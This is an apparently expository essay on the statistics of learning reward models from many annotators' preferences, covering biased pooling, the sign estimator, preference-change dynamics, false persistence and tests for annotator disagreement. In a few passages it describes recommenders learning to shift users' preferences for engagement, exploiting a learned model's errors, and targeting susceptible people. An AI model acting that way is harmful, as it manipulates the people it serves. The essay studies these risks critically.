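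The argument shows that average reward is a consistent target, but not that it is fair. It also assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing for everyone. Since choices alone can't separate strong preferences from consistent answers, someone with a mild preference who answers carefully could count as much in the average as someone who cares deeply. Averaging is one of several rules for choosing a single behaviour for people who differ, and Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question.

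How close developers can get to the average depends on what they know about the annotators:

| What developers know | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They cannot recover the average ranking in general |
| Which two answers came from the same person | Correct the pooled fit approximately |
| An answer from every type on every comparison | Recover the average exactly with unlimited data, but at the cost of discarding every disagreement |
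| Each annotator's type, with enough data to fit a model for each | Average the separate models |

The approximate correction uses the fact that the choice share depends on how much people differ as well as on the average gap. If d̄ is the average gap and V is the variance of the gap across people, then

Σⱼ wⱼσ(dⱼ) ≈ σ(d̄) + ½σ″(d̄)V.

Here σ″ is the second derivative of σ, which measures how sharply the curve bends. The standard method keeps only the first term. Shirali and colleagues estimate V from pairs of answers by the same person. This works because the more people differ from one another, the more consistent each person's answers are compared with what the overall share would suggest. In the 60/40 example, the first term alone predicts that people choose A 40% of the time, and adding the second term, with their estimate of V, raises this to 47%. The true figure is 53.6%, so the correction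 removes just over half of the error. The correction is more accurate when people's preferences are closer together.

The exact method keeps only unanimous answers. Suppose developers show A and B to a panel of five people, three from the first group and two from the second. All five choose A with probability 0.881³ × 0.018² ≈ 0.00022 and all five choose B with probability 0.119³ × 0.982² ≈ 0.00163. The ratio of the first probability to the second is e⁻², and dividing the exponent by five gives −0.4, the exact average gap. In general, this ratio depends only on the sum of everyone's gaps, so each preference counts in proportion to its strength. But the panel would be unanimous only about once in 540 comparisons.

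Shirali and colleagues prove that a large class of methods cannot avoid this waste. If there are more than three types of annotator, any method that trains the AI system directly on the comparisons and reliably finds the best system must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The theorem covers training objectives that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the system and its starting model assign to them. Fitting a separate reward model to each type avoids the problem, because each model can learn from all of its type's answers.

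They also tested the unanimous method on a language model, with three simulated types of annotator who liked long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model matched the average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, and one trained on unanimous answers matched it on 93.9%. To get those answers, they sampled each panel repeatedly until its members agreed, so the comparison leaves out most of the work of collecting them.

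### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a method that works with anonymous data. It chooses r to maximize the number of comparisons in which the option people chose has the higher score, rather than to maximize the log-likelihood. This number doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are.

The method requires an assumption that rules out the example of the two indistinguishable populations. People's departures from the average reward must be *symmetric*, meaning that for every group whose rewards differ from the average by certain amounts across the options, an equally large group differs by the same amounts in the opposite direction. People then choose each of two options half the time if their average rewards are equal, and otherwise choose the one with the higher average more than half the time. The majority choice on each pair therefore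 shows which option has the higher average reward, and the sign estimator follows the majority.

In the 60/40 example, preferences are not symmetric around the average gap of −0.4, since 60% of people are 2.4 units above it and 40% are 3.6 units below. The sign estimator would still rank A first, because people choose A 53.6% of the time. Aouad and colleagues motivate their method with a similar case, in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit and 30% prefer the other by a much larger amount. Both the standard method and the sign estimator would get this case wrong, because people choose the first option at least 51% of the time however strongly the minority feels.

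The method helps when the reward model has to express preferences about many responses through a limited set of features. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Half of the annotators give detail a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of −1, while the other half give them 0 and 1. On average, detail has a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0, and preferences are symmetric around that average. If differences in the features follow a standard normal distribution, the pooled model weights each person's preferences by how unpredictable their choices are:

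pooled weights ∝ average of [σ′(x·b) × b].

Here b is a person's weights, x is the difference in features between two responses, x·b is the reward gap, and σ′ is the slope of σ. The slope is small when the gap is large, so people with strong preferences have less influence on the pooled model. In this example, the first half gets a multiplier of 0.141 and the second half 0.207. The pooled model therefore gives warmth 23% as much weight as detail, even though the average person gives it none. With enough varied data, the sign estimator would give warmth no weight.

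Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, created by giving a language model summaries of real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people's preferences did not have to be symmetric. The pooled model disagreed with the average reward on about 12% of comparisons, and the sign estimator on about 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted annotators into two, three or five groups, even though that method used information about which answers came from the same person. The published abstract of *The Sign Estimator* (ICML 2026) also reports better predictions on real human-feedback datasets.

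The sign estimator returns a ranking, or the relative weights of features, but not the absolute strength of people's preferences. It also needs a lot of data, because the proven bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons. Halving that bound takes about eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times for most standard estimates. Developers can still easily try it on an existing dataset, since it changes only the training objective and doesn't require annotator identities. But if each person answers only once, developers can't tell from the data whether preferences are symmetric.

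### When no score fits the choices

In the 60/40 example, the pooled model predicts people's choices perfectly but still ranks the options contrary to their average reward. In other cases, it can't predict the choices at all. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) separate two reasons for this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

A reward model first converts a response into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and then computes a score from them. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score. The *excess loss* is how much worse the model predicts choices than someone who knew the exact share of people choosing each option. For a given pair, let p̄ be the true share and p̃ the average share among all pairs that the representation can't distinguish from it. Dong and colleagues show that

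excess loss = E[D(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[D(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))].

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another and is zero if they are equal. E is the average over pairs, and Δr is the model's score gap. The first term is the error from treating different responses as the same. The second is the error from aggregation, which forces the remaining preferences into a single set of scores.

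They illustrate the second term with three responses, where two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This happens if a third of people rank them ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. To predict these shares, the model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, each by log 2 ≈ 0.69. But the three gaps always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The model does best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair and leaves an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison.

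If the representation can't distinguish A from C, the cycle can't be detected. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so on average they beat B half the time, as equal scores predict. The aggregation term is now zero, but the representation term has risen to 0.057, so the total is unchanged.

Dong and colleagues argue that richer representations lower the first term but expose more cycles, which tends to raise the second. In experiments with synthetic preferences and with real preferences about jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. More detail cannot make the best possible model worse, because a model with a richer representation can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. The higher totals for richer representations must therefore come from how the models were fitted or from added restrictions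 on their scores.

The decomposition helps explain why a reward model predicts poorly, but a low excess loss doesn't mean that its ranking is right. In the 60/40 example, both terms are zero.

### When pooling leaves the ranking intact

Pooling is safe when people rank the options in the same order and differ only in how strongly they feel. If everyone prefers A to B, each person is more likely to choose A over any third option than to choose B over it. A therefore has a higher Borda count than B, as well as a higher average reward.

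This can fail if different annotators see different pairs. Suppose everyone ranks A first, B second and C third, but careless annotators compare A with C and choose A only 55% of the time, while careful ones compare B with C and choose B 90% of the time. If people choose A over B 60% of the time and each pair is compared equally often, A wins 57.5% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so the pooled model ranks B first. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* warns that differences in reliability can create this kind of inconsistency in real datasets. Assigning pairs to annotators at random prevents this.

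A model with limited features can fail in the same way. Micha (2025) reports in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A.

Disagreement about the order is also harmless if everyone's preferences are weak, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero. If the groups in the 60/40 example preferred A by 0.5 and B by 1, people would choose A 48.1% of the time. The pooled model would favour B by 0.08, close to the true average of 0.1. If both preferences grew in proportion, the ranking would stay correct until they reached about 1.3 and 2.6.

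Stronger disagreements don't distort the pooled ranking if no option is more divisive than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the average ranking if people's departures from the average are independent between options and have the same distribution for each, provided that some of the disagreements are small. A matter of taste, such as which of several equally long jokes is funniest, might come close to meeting these conditions. Political questions probably don't, because someone's view on one usually predicts their view on another.

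Aouad and colleagues give a similar condition for models that use a weighted sum of features. Standard pooling finds the right relative weights if differences in the features are independent and normally distributed, and if people, however much they agree with the average, are equally likely to depart from it in either direction on everything else. The detail-and-warmth example fails the second requirement because the people who care most about detail all dislike warmth.

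A pooled reward model can rank two responses correctly but get the gap between their scores wrong. Suppose half of the population prefers A to B by 3 units and the other half prefers B to A by 1. On average, A is preferred by 1 unit, but people choose A 61% of the time, so the pooled model scores A only 0.45 higher. Developers usually train a system to balance its score against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the smaller gap, the same penalty would keep the system closer to its original behaviour than if it were trained on the average reward.

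## Learning how preferences change from many people's histories

A developer whose system interacts with the same people for months needs to learn both what they want today and T, the rule by which their cognitive states change. Carroll and colleagues propose Algorithm 1, which learns both from many people at once under the shared-reward and shared-dynamics assumptions.

### How Algorithm 1 works

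Algorithm 1 takes two inputs. The first is a group of people whom the developer can question today, each in a known cognitive state. The second is a set of histories, possibly of different lengths, that record the world state, the cognitive state and the system's action at every step. The developer then follows these steps:

1. List the cognitive states that the people are in today. This list becomes Θ.
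2. For each θ on the list, gather everyone in that state and run a reward-learning method on them as if they were one person. The result is an estimate of R_θ.
3. Estimate T from the histories.
4. Combine the estimated reward functions and T into a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

In step 1, the people must between them occupy every state in Θ, and in step 3, their histories must cover the space of transitions. The AI personal trainer example has two cognitive states and two actions, so the histories must cover four combinations of state and action. If earlier versions of the trainer never nudged an energised person, the histories contain no evidence of what such a nudge does.

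States that only a new system could produce are the hardest to cover. Carroll and colleagues count a state as reachable if some way of running the system could produce it, but the list in step 1 contains only states that somebody is already in. If a new companion chatbot could make people dependent in a way that nobody is today, Algorithm 1 would return no reward function for that state.

The algorithm also needs observations of θ. A log of clicks or ratings doesn't contain it, so the developer would have to ask people about their state or infer it.

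Carroll and colleagues leave the method in step 3 open. With a handful of states, the obvious one is counting. Leaving out the world state, write N(θ, a, θ′) for the number of times that anybody in state θ moved to θ′ after action a. The estimate is

T̂(θ′ | θ, a) = N(θ, a, θ′) / N(θ, a),

where N(θ, a) is the number of times that action a followed state θ. The counts add up everyone's steps and have no index for the person. If people in fact follow different rules, then with plenty of data the estimate approaches

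T̂(θ′ | θ, a) = Σⱼ wⱼ(θ, a) Tⱼ(θ′ | θ, a).

Here Tⱼ is person j's own rule, and wⱼ(θ, a) is the share of the records with state θ and action a that come from person j. The weights depend on θ because people spend different amounts of time in each state, and this dependence causes most of the problems described in the rest of this section.

A nudge energises Diana 80% of the time and Omar 10% of the time. Pooling their records gives the average, 45%, only if both receive the same number of nudges. Suppose instead that the trainer nudges each of them whenever they are tired, and that an energised person is always tired again at the next step. Diana is then tired at 56% of steps and Omar at 91%, so Omar supplies 62% of the records of nudges. The pooled estimate is 0.62 × 10% + 0.38 × 80% ≈ 37%, which matches neither person's rate nor their average.

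Economists met this problem in panel data, which are repeated observations of the same people, firms or industries. In *Estimating long-run relationships from dynamic heterogeneous panels*, Pesaran and Smith (1995) compared a static case with a dynamic one, in which the present depends on the past. If effects differ randomly between groups, pooling gives unbiased estimates of the average effect in the static case. In the dynamic case, the pooled estimates are inconsistent (they don't approach the average however much data there is), and Pesaran and Smith call them "potentially highly misleading". A developer who only needs an average can therefore get one by pooling in some static problems, but shouldn't expect to get one for T.

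### Writing a person's type into the state

Adding every lasting trait to θ makes the shared-dynamics assumption true for any population, as noted earlier. To do this, let c be a person's type, which never changes, and let the new cognitive state be the pair (θ, c). Then define one rule for everybody:

T((θ′, c) | (θ, c), a) = T_c(θ′ | θ, a).

Diana's state is now (tired, easily nudged) and Omar's is (tired, hard to nudge). Both follow T, and they respond differently because their states differ. Only the description of their states has changed. The assumption that they share T can always be made to hold this way, so it has no content until somebody specifies what θ contains.

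Adding people's traits to the state requires more data. If people differ in k traits that each take one of two values, there are 2^k types of people, and the histories must cover 2^k times as many states. The trainer's four combinations of state and action become 4,096 with ten traits and about 4.2 million with twenty. If 100,000 recorded steps were spread evenly, they would supply about 24 steps per combination with ten traits and about one step for every 42 combinations with twenty.

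If a trait affects how people change but not how they evaluate behaviour, it doesn't require separate reward functions, so the developer can still pool feedback from Diana and Omar in step 2 and separate them only in step 3. The developer can also assume that traits combine in a simple way, for example that each one raises or lowers the log-odds of a change by a fixed amount. Ten traits then require ten extra numbers for each transition probability, instead of multiplying the number of rules by 1,024. But this assumes that a trait has the same effect on everyone who has it, which is a weaker version of the assumption that everyone's preferences change in the same way and could also be false.

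Neither helps if the developer doesn't know each person's type. The developer may know people's ages and languages, but usually doesn't know how easily a nudge changes their preferences.

### An experiment in which everyone follows one rule

The closest implementation Carroll and colleagues knew of in 2024 was their own earlier work on recommender systems, which choose what to show people in a feed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted to predict, before a new recommender was deployed, how it would change people's preferences. They used simulated people because real people's preferences can't be observed directly and so can't be used to check the predictions.

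In the simulation, preferences and items are both directions on a circle, and an item suits a person better when the angle between the item and their preference is smaller. At each step, the recommender offers a mix of items, and the person picks one according to a logistic choice model. The person expects future offers to resemble the most common items in the current one, and their preferences tend to shift towards ones that such offers would satisfy. People also choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. Because consistent choosers are easier to please, a recommender can increase engagement by moving people to those parts.

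The dataset contained 10,000 histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training. Unlike Algorithm 1, the method did not observe θ. A small neural network read the offers and choices so far and returned a probability distribution over the person's next preferences. Training adjusted the network until the choice model, given those preferences, predicted the next choice well. The developers had to supply the choice model, but not the rule for how preferences change. To predict what a new recommender would do, they repeated a cycle in which the network predicted the person's preferences, the recommender made an offer, and a simulated choice was added to the history.

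The network predicted preferences in histories outside its training data about as well as exact inference with the true rule did. It also predicted well how preferences would drift under a recommender that picked items at random, although no training history came from exactly that recommender.

It did less well on recommenders that had learned to change people. Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by how well its items suited people's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the sum of these three scores, and higher is better.

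| Recommender | Where it was trained | True score | Score according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-run engagement | On the simulated people | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Same, with a penalty for shifting preferences | On the simulated people | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | On the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Same, with a penalty for shifting preferences | On the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

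The learned model correctly scored both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalised ones. Its errors were largest for the unpenalised recommenders, which it scored too high. The one in the first row scored −1.09 by the preferences people would have developed with random recommendations, but the model estimated 2.05. The unpenalised recommenders probably led people through histories unlike any in the training data. The third row has the largest error, perhaps because that recommender learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

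The 2022 paper's experiment could not test the shared-dynamics assumption because the simulation built it in. According to the appendix, every simulated person has the same flexibility parameter (λ = 0.9), which governs how they trade present preferences against new ones, and the same curve relating consistency to position on the circle. They differ only in their starting preferences, drawn from a distribution around 130° with a standard deviation of 20°, and in the random events that follow. The experiment is evidence that a network can learn a complicated hidden rule from offers and choices when everyone follows the same rule.

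Few other works learn from data how preferences change. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) review how researchers model the effect of recommendations on preferences. Most of the work they describe takes its rule for how preferences change from psychology or from the study of how opinions spread. They name two works that learn the rule from data, the one discussed above and another that deals mainly with changes that recommendations do not cause.

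### Different changes can come from one rule

The same item can shift Ana's preferences one way and Ben's the other even if both follow the same rule T, because the change under T can depend on a person's starting preferences.

Biased assimilation is a good example. It is the tendency to move towards content one already agrees with and away from content one rejects. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, write a person's preferences as a vector p of length 1 and an item as a vector q of length 1. The person's affinity for the item is the inner product p·q, which is positive if they like it. After they see the item, their preferences become

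p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η > 0 sets the speed of change. If p·q is positive, the person moves towards q, and if it is negative, they move away.

Let η = 1 and suppose Ana starts with an affinity of 0.2 for the item and Ben with −0.2. Their affinities become 0.38 and −0.38 after they see the item once, and 0.99 and −0.99 after they see it five times. Dean and Morgenstern prove that when a recommender repeats one item, the preferences of everyone who liked it at the start converge to q, and those of everyone who disliked it converge to −q. Earlier work with the same rule found that even items chosen at random eventually split a population into two camps.

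Ana and Ben follow the same rule, and Algorithm 1 could learn it from both their histories as long as θ includes their affinities. If θ left out the affinities, Ana and Ben would seem to be in the same state, and the pooled estimate would be that the item has no effect on average. People who share a rule can also change differently by chance, because T gives only probabilities. Evidence against a shared rule would be a difference in how often people make the same change from the same state after the same action.

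Real people may not behave like Ana and Ben. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites audits of real recommenders that did not find polarisation as strong as theoretical models imply. The paper formalises three other effects from psychology. In mere exposure, people come to like what they see often. In operant conditioning, they move towards content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse. In hedonic adaptation, their satisfaction returns to a personal baseline.

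If Ana followed mere exposure and Ben hedonic adaptation, the shared-dynamics assumption would be false even if they began with identical preferences. A sports programme that Ana dislikes would gradually win her over, while Ben would return to disliking it. People can also follow the same kind of rule at different speeds. In Curmei and colleagues' version of mere exposure,

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + γ(vₜ − πₜ),

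where π is the person's preference vector, v is the item, and γ is the fraction of the distance between them that one exposure closes. If γ is 0.1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, no description of their present preferences will make their changes agree. The description would have to include γ.

Such differences are hard to measure from short histories. Mere exposure can be rewritten as πₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)πₜ + γvₜ, so a fraction 1 − γ of the old preference persists. Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Heterogeneous Autoregressions in Short T Panel Data Models*, study equations of this form in which the fraction varies between people. They find that standard estimators that assume the same fraction for everyone are biased. A simple alternative estimates the average fraction well in moderately large samples, but estimating how much the fraction varies requires much larger samples and variation that isn't too close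 to zero. A developer could therefore learn how persistent preferences are on average with much less data than it would need to tell whether people differ.

### False persistence

Mixing people with different rules can also create an influence that exists in nobody. Suppose half of the trainer's users are energised on 90% of days and the other half on 10% of days. Yesterday has no effect on today for anyone. On a given day, 90% of the energised people belong to the energetic half, so the chance that an energised person is energised again tomorrow is

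0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Among people who are tired, only 10% belong to the energetic half, so their chance of being energised tomorrow is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

In a model fitted to everyone's histories, being energised today appears to raise the chance of being energised tomorrow from 18% to 82%. This is false persistence, in which a past state seems to have a lasting effect because it indicates which kind of person someone is.

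More generally, suppose that each person is in state 1 with their own fixed probability p in every period. If p has mean m and variance V across people, the apparent effect of the past state is

P(1 after 1) − P(1 after 0) = V / (m(1 − m)).

In the example, V is 0.16 and m is 0.5, so the effect is 0.64. It is never negative, and it shrinks quickly as people become more alike. If the two halves were energised on 60% and 40% of days, the effect would be only 0.04.

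In the pooled model, getting a tired person energised today raises their chance of being energised tomorrow by 0.64, the day after by 0.64² ≈ 0.41, and so on, for a total of about 1.8 extra energised days later. An AI trainer that plans with this model and values energised days would be willing to annoy people considerably to get them energised today, even though the true benefit after today is zero.

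Economists call this problem spurious state dependence. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) explains it with urns. Each person draws a ball from an urn every period and puts it back, and a red ball might mean that the person is employed. If the urns have different proportions of red balls, people who drew red before are more likely to draw red again, although no draw affects any other. If the urns start out identical but each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn, past draws do change the chance of drawing red later. Data on a population can look much the same in both cases.

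Heckman then estimated how much recent work experience affected whether married American women were employed. For women aged 45 to 59, the estimated effect was 1.46 in a model that left out lasting differences between the women and 0.136, less than a tenth as much, in a model that included them. Some effect remained for this group, but he found no evidence of one for women aged 30 to 44.

The model that ignored differences between women also predicted too few who worked in every year or in none. The trainer's pooled model has the same flaw. It predicts that 8% of users will be energised on ten days in a row, when the true figure is 17%, because it cannot represent people who are nearly always energised. Heckman found that last year's employment was a poor stand-in for the missing differences.

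If the trainer observes each user on only two days, no analysis can detect the mistake, because a population in which everyone follows the 82% and 18% rule would produce the same pairs of days in the same proportions. The trainer needs a third observation of each person to tell the two populations apart, and the tests in the next section rely on it. This extra observation is sometimes easy to collect. Nakamura and Nakamura (1985) note that the 1970 US census asked people when they had last worked and could easily have asked for every period in which they had worked. A developer can similarly ask people about their past preferences, though people remember these imperfectly.

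### Why separate models are not an easy cure

In the simplest case, Heckman's remedy is to give each person their own baseline, so that the data show only whether someone departs from what is normal for them. This works well with long histories but tends to err in the opposite direction with short ones.

Calculating a rate from each person's short history and then averaging those rates can give a biased result. The same happens with coin tosses. Three tosses of a fair coin can produce eight sequences, and six of them have at least one toss that follows a head. The share of those tosses that are also heads, averaged over the six sequences, is 5/12, or about 42%, although every toss has a 50% chance of heads. Similarly, if people had a 50% chance of being energised each day, regardless of the day before, a developer who made this calculation for each person over three days and then averaged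 the results would wrongly conclude that being energised makes people slightly less likely to be energised the next day.

The industries Pesaran and Smith used as an illustration each had 30 years of data, more than most annotators supply. In *Pooled mean group estimation of dynamic heterogeneous panels*, Pesaran, Shin and Smith (1999) propose a compromise in which groups share their long-run relationships but adjust to them in their own ways. This method is also meant for datasets with a long history for each group.

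A person's baseline may also drift. Heckman describes another urn in which somebody replaces a random handful of balls after each draw, whatever colour was drawn. Past draws then help predict the next one, but older draws help less. An unrecorded spell of stress could create the same pattern in the trainer's data by making someone tired for several weeks. A model that gives each person a fixed baseline would miss this temporary change. Heckman concluded that the unmeasured influences on women's employment did fade in this way.

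A model's estimates can depend heavily on which of these explanations it allows for. According to *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models*, economists had come to agree that lasting differences between women explained much of the persistence in their employment. Hyslop (1999) then let other unmeasured influences fade gradually, and the estimated importance of lasting differences fell substantially. These economists could observe whether someone had a job. A developer who has to infer cognitive states from a few choices has a harder problem, because errors in the inferred states make them look less persistent than they are. If a person's state stays the same 90% of the time, but the developer records it wrongly 10% of the time, the recorded state stays the same only 76% of the time.

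### A hidden susceptible minority

Pooling can also average a large effect on a few people over everyone. In a 2024 example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Suppose one exposure has a 90% chance of converting each person in a susceptible 10% of the population, and no chance of converting anyone else. Then 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of people convert, and a pooled model estimates a 9% chance for each person.

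After a single exposure, the model's predicted number of converts matches the actual number. If conversion is permanent and the recommender keeps showing the content to everyone, the prediction soon differs from the actual number.

| Exposures | Converts if everyone has a 9% chance | True share of converts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |

So the pooled model greatly overstates how many people the content can convert, and it understates the risk to susceptible people by a factor of ten. Understating the risk is the more dangerous error if the developer has a rule such as "take no action that has more than a 10% chance of converting someone". The exposure would pass because the model estimates the chance at 9%, even though it is 90% for one person in ten.

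The estimate also depends on how long the histories are, because nearly all susceptible people convert early and leave the pool of people who haven't converted. If the developer fits the model to two exposures per person, dropping each person once they convert, the estimated chance falls from 9% to 5%. With ten exposures, it is about 1%. Nobody's susceptibility changes, but a developer who saw these three estimates might conclude that people get used to the content.

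Experiments that report only averages also don't show whether everyone's preferences changed in the same way. Curmei and colleagues cite a study in which people saw pictures of made-up products, and each further exposure raised the average rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. Everyone's rating might have risen by 0.2 points, or one person in ten might have raised theirs by 2 points while the rest didn't change. The 2022 experiment likewise averages its measures of preference shifts over 1,000 simulated histories, so a drastic change in a few people could look like a mild one in everybody, even if the model had predicted each person correctly.

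Concentrated effects matter more once the system can recognise who is susceptible, since it may then have an incentive to exploit them.

### What a person's history can repair

The network in the 2022 experiment based its predictions on everything the recommender had offered a person and everything the person had chosen, not just on their last state. Using this history can correct much of the error from assuming that everyone's preferences change in the same way, because it contains clues about the person's type.

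The trainer can make the best possible prediction by using Bayes' rule. Each energised day multiplies the odds that someone belongs to the energetic half by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each tired day divides them by 9. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of the pooled model that uses only the last day.

| Days so far | Chance of an energised day next, from the last day only | From the whole history |
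|---|---|---|
| Energised | 82% | 82% |
| Energised, energised | 82% | 89% |
| Tired, energised | 82% | 50% |
| Energised, energised, energised, tired | 18% | 89% |

After four days, an estimate based on the whole history is almost right for a typical member of either half, but one based on the last day alone is badly wrong for an energetic person whose only tired day was the last.

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to expect a network to learn such predictions without anyone specifying the types. Their formal model has an internal state z, which contains whatever affects a person's behaviour in the long run and so can include a lasting type. With unlimited data, the network that predicts choices best is the one that infers z from the history as well as possible. The network therefore has to infer the type, but the developer need not list 2^k combinations. This argument applies to an ideal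 network. The experiment had no types to find, so it doesn't show how close a real network would come with 7,500 histories of ten steps. A type that makes up one person in a thousand would appear in only about seven or eight of those histories.

History also doesn't help with new people, because they don't have any yet. Without information about a person, a model can at best predict a 9% chance of conversion. One exposure is nearly enough to show whether someone is susceptible. Anyone who converts must be, and for someone who doesn't, the chance that they are susceptible drops from 10% to 1.1%. But by then, 90% of the susceptible people have converted. If the change is harmful and hard to reverse, the developer has to identify susceptible people in a safer way, such as from their responses to milder content. The training data must then include enough people who saw both the milder content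 and the content that causes the change.

Noisy feedback makes the inference slower. Suppose the developer can't see who has converted, and instead asks a question to which 80% of converts and 20% of everyone else say yes. One yes after an exposure raises the chance that a person is susceptible from 10% to only 29%.

Even a model that reads whole histories can predict false persistence again under a new system. Suppose the trainer starts booking exercise classes that leave everyone energised for the day. In the old data, only energetic people had five energised days in a row, so a model trained on those data would treat five energised days during the classes as strong evidence that a person is energetic. It would predict about a 90% chance that the person is energised on the day after the classes end, but for half of the users the true chance is 10%. The model can avoid this mistake only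 if its training data include classes that the trainer assigned without regard to who was energetic. It could then learn that being energised on the day of a class is weak evidence about a person. Carroll and colleagues' dataset had this kind of variety, because the recommenders that produced it made many of their offers at random. They caution that predictions may be less accurate when a new recommender leads to histories unlike the old ones.

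Their method can also estimate how a person's preferences would have developed if a different recommender had served them from the beginning. One network estimates the person's starting preferences from their actual history, and another simulates a new history from those preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this discards everything else about the person's internal state. The simulation therefore loses much of what the actual history could reveal about the person's type. If Ana and Ben started with the same preferences, it would treat them alike even if Ben's actual history showed that he is easily converted.

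Finally, the network depends on a choice model that the developer supplies, which is the same for everyone. Carroll and colleagues found that moderate errors in this model did limited harm, while larger ones made the results worse. A wrong choice model also predicted held-out choices less well, which gives developers a way to notice the problem. But in these tests, the model was wrong in the same way for every simulated person. If Omar answers more carelessly than Diana and the choice model treats them as equally careful, the network may interpret his inconsistent answers as changes in what he wants.

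## Testing whether annotators can be pooled

Suppose 70% of the answers to a question favour A over B, and each answer comes from a different person. Everybody might lean towards A and pick it 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always pick A and the other 30% always pick B. Collecting one answer per person cannot distinguish these populations, however many people answer, so the tests below need other kinds of data.

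| Test | Data it needs | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people the same question twice | Annotator identities and some repeated questions | Choice noise from lasting division |
| Repeat questions within and between sessions | At least two sessions per person | Choice noise from change |
| Observe each person three times | A record of cognitive states at three points | A shared rule of change from fixed types |
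| Choose the system's actions at random | Control over what the system does | A lasting effect from a sign of who someone is |
| Compare pooled and personal models on held-out answers | Enough answers per person to fit and check a model | Differences that improve predictions from ones that don't |

The order matters because choice noise can pass for change, and errors in recording people's states can pass for differences between people.

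### Asking twice

If everybody picks A 70% of the time, a person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If each person always picks the same option, the probability is 100%.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version. Let p be a person's probability of choosing A. Then

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = 2 Var(p),

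where Var(p) is the variance of p across people. In both populations above, two people chosen at random disagree 42% of the time. One person's answers also disagree 42% of the time in the first population, so the variance is zero. They never disagree in the second, so the gap is 42 points. If a developer found that people contradicted themselves 20% of the time, the gap would be 22 points, just over half the maximum for a 70% question.

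The formula requires no particular model of choice, but it assumes that p stays the same and that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. If an annotator remembered their first answer and repeated it, that would look like a firm preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats and using a different session where possible.

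A lasting difference in p can also come from differences in reliability. Two people may share a reward function that favours A, but the careful one picks A 95% of the time and the careless one 55%. If everyone shares a reward function that favours A, nobody should pick B more than half the time, however careless they are, so at most half of the people who picked B the first time should pick it again. In the divided population, all of them would. A figure well above half means that some people lean towards B, either because they want something different or because something has misled them.

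A hundred people are plenty to tell 58% self-agreement from 100%. Detecting a modest amount of division takes more people. A developer needs about 760 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 63% self-agreement from 58%, even if the overall share for A is already known. The repeats can be spread across many questions if the developer only wants an average.

Worst-case guarantees require much more data. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by τ, which is four times Var(p), and suppose the developer will personalise the model if τ exceeds some threshold. For one question with τ 0.1 away from the threshold, their bound calls for about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single answers to decide correctly with 95% confidence. Their simulations used only 512 single answers and at most 64 repeated pairs per question, but the cases were easy because τ was 0.02 or 0.35 and the threshold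 was 0.15.

Forced choices can also conceal people who have no preference. An even split between A and B could come from people who lean neither way, from two opposed camps, or from people who can't compare the options and pick one because they have to. Asking each person the same question twice identifies the opposed camps, but the developer has to let annotators decline to choose to identify those who can't compare the options. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs both repeated answers and the option to decline to estimate the overall preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of people with no answer. They tested this only on synthetic data and assume that people with no preference pick each option equally often when forced, whereas real annotators might favour whichever option comes first.

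### When nobody answers twice

If developers can't link answers to people, they may still learn something by asking a different kind of question, such as the three-way comparisons that Chidambaram and colleagues propose. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, they argue that when groups have systematically different preferences, binary labels mix the groups' signals, and nobody can separate them without additional structure.

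Adding a third response can help distinguish populations that two-way comparisons cannot. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each response wins half of its two-way comparisons, just as it would if everybody were indifferent and answered at random. If each person instead picks the best of the three, the divided population picks A half the time, C half the time and B never, while the indifferent one picks each response a third of the time, so one anonymous answer per person is enough to tell the two populations apart.

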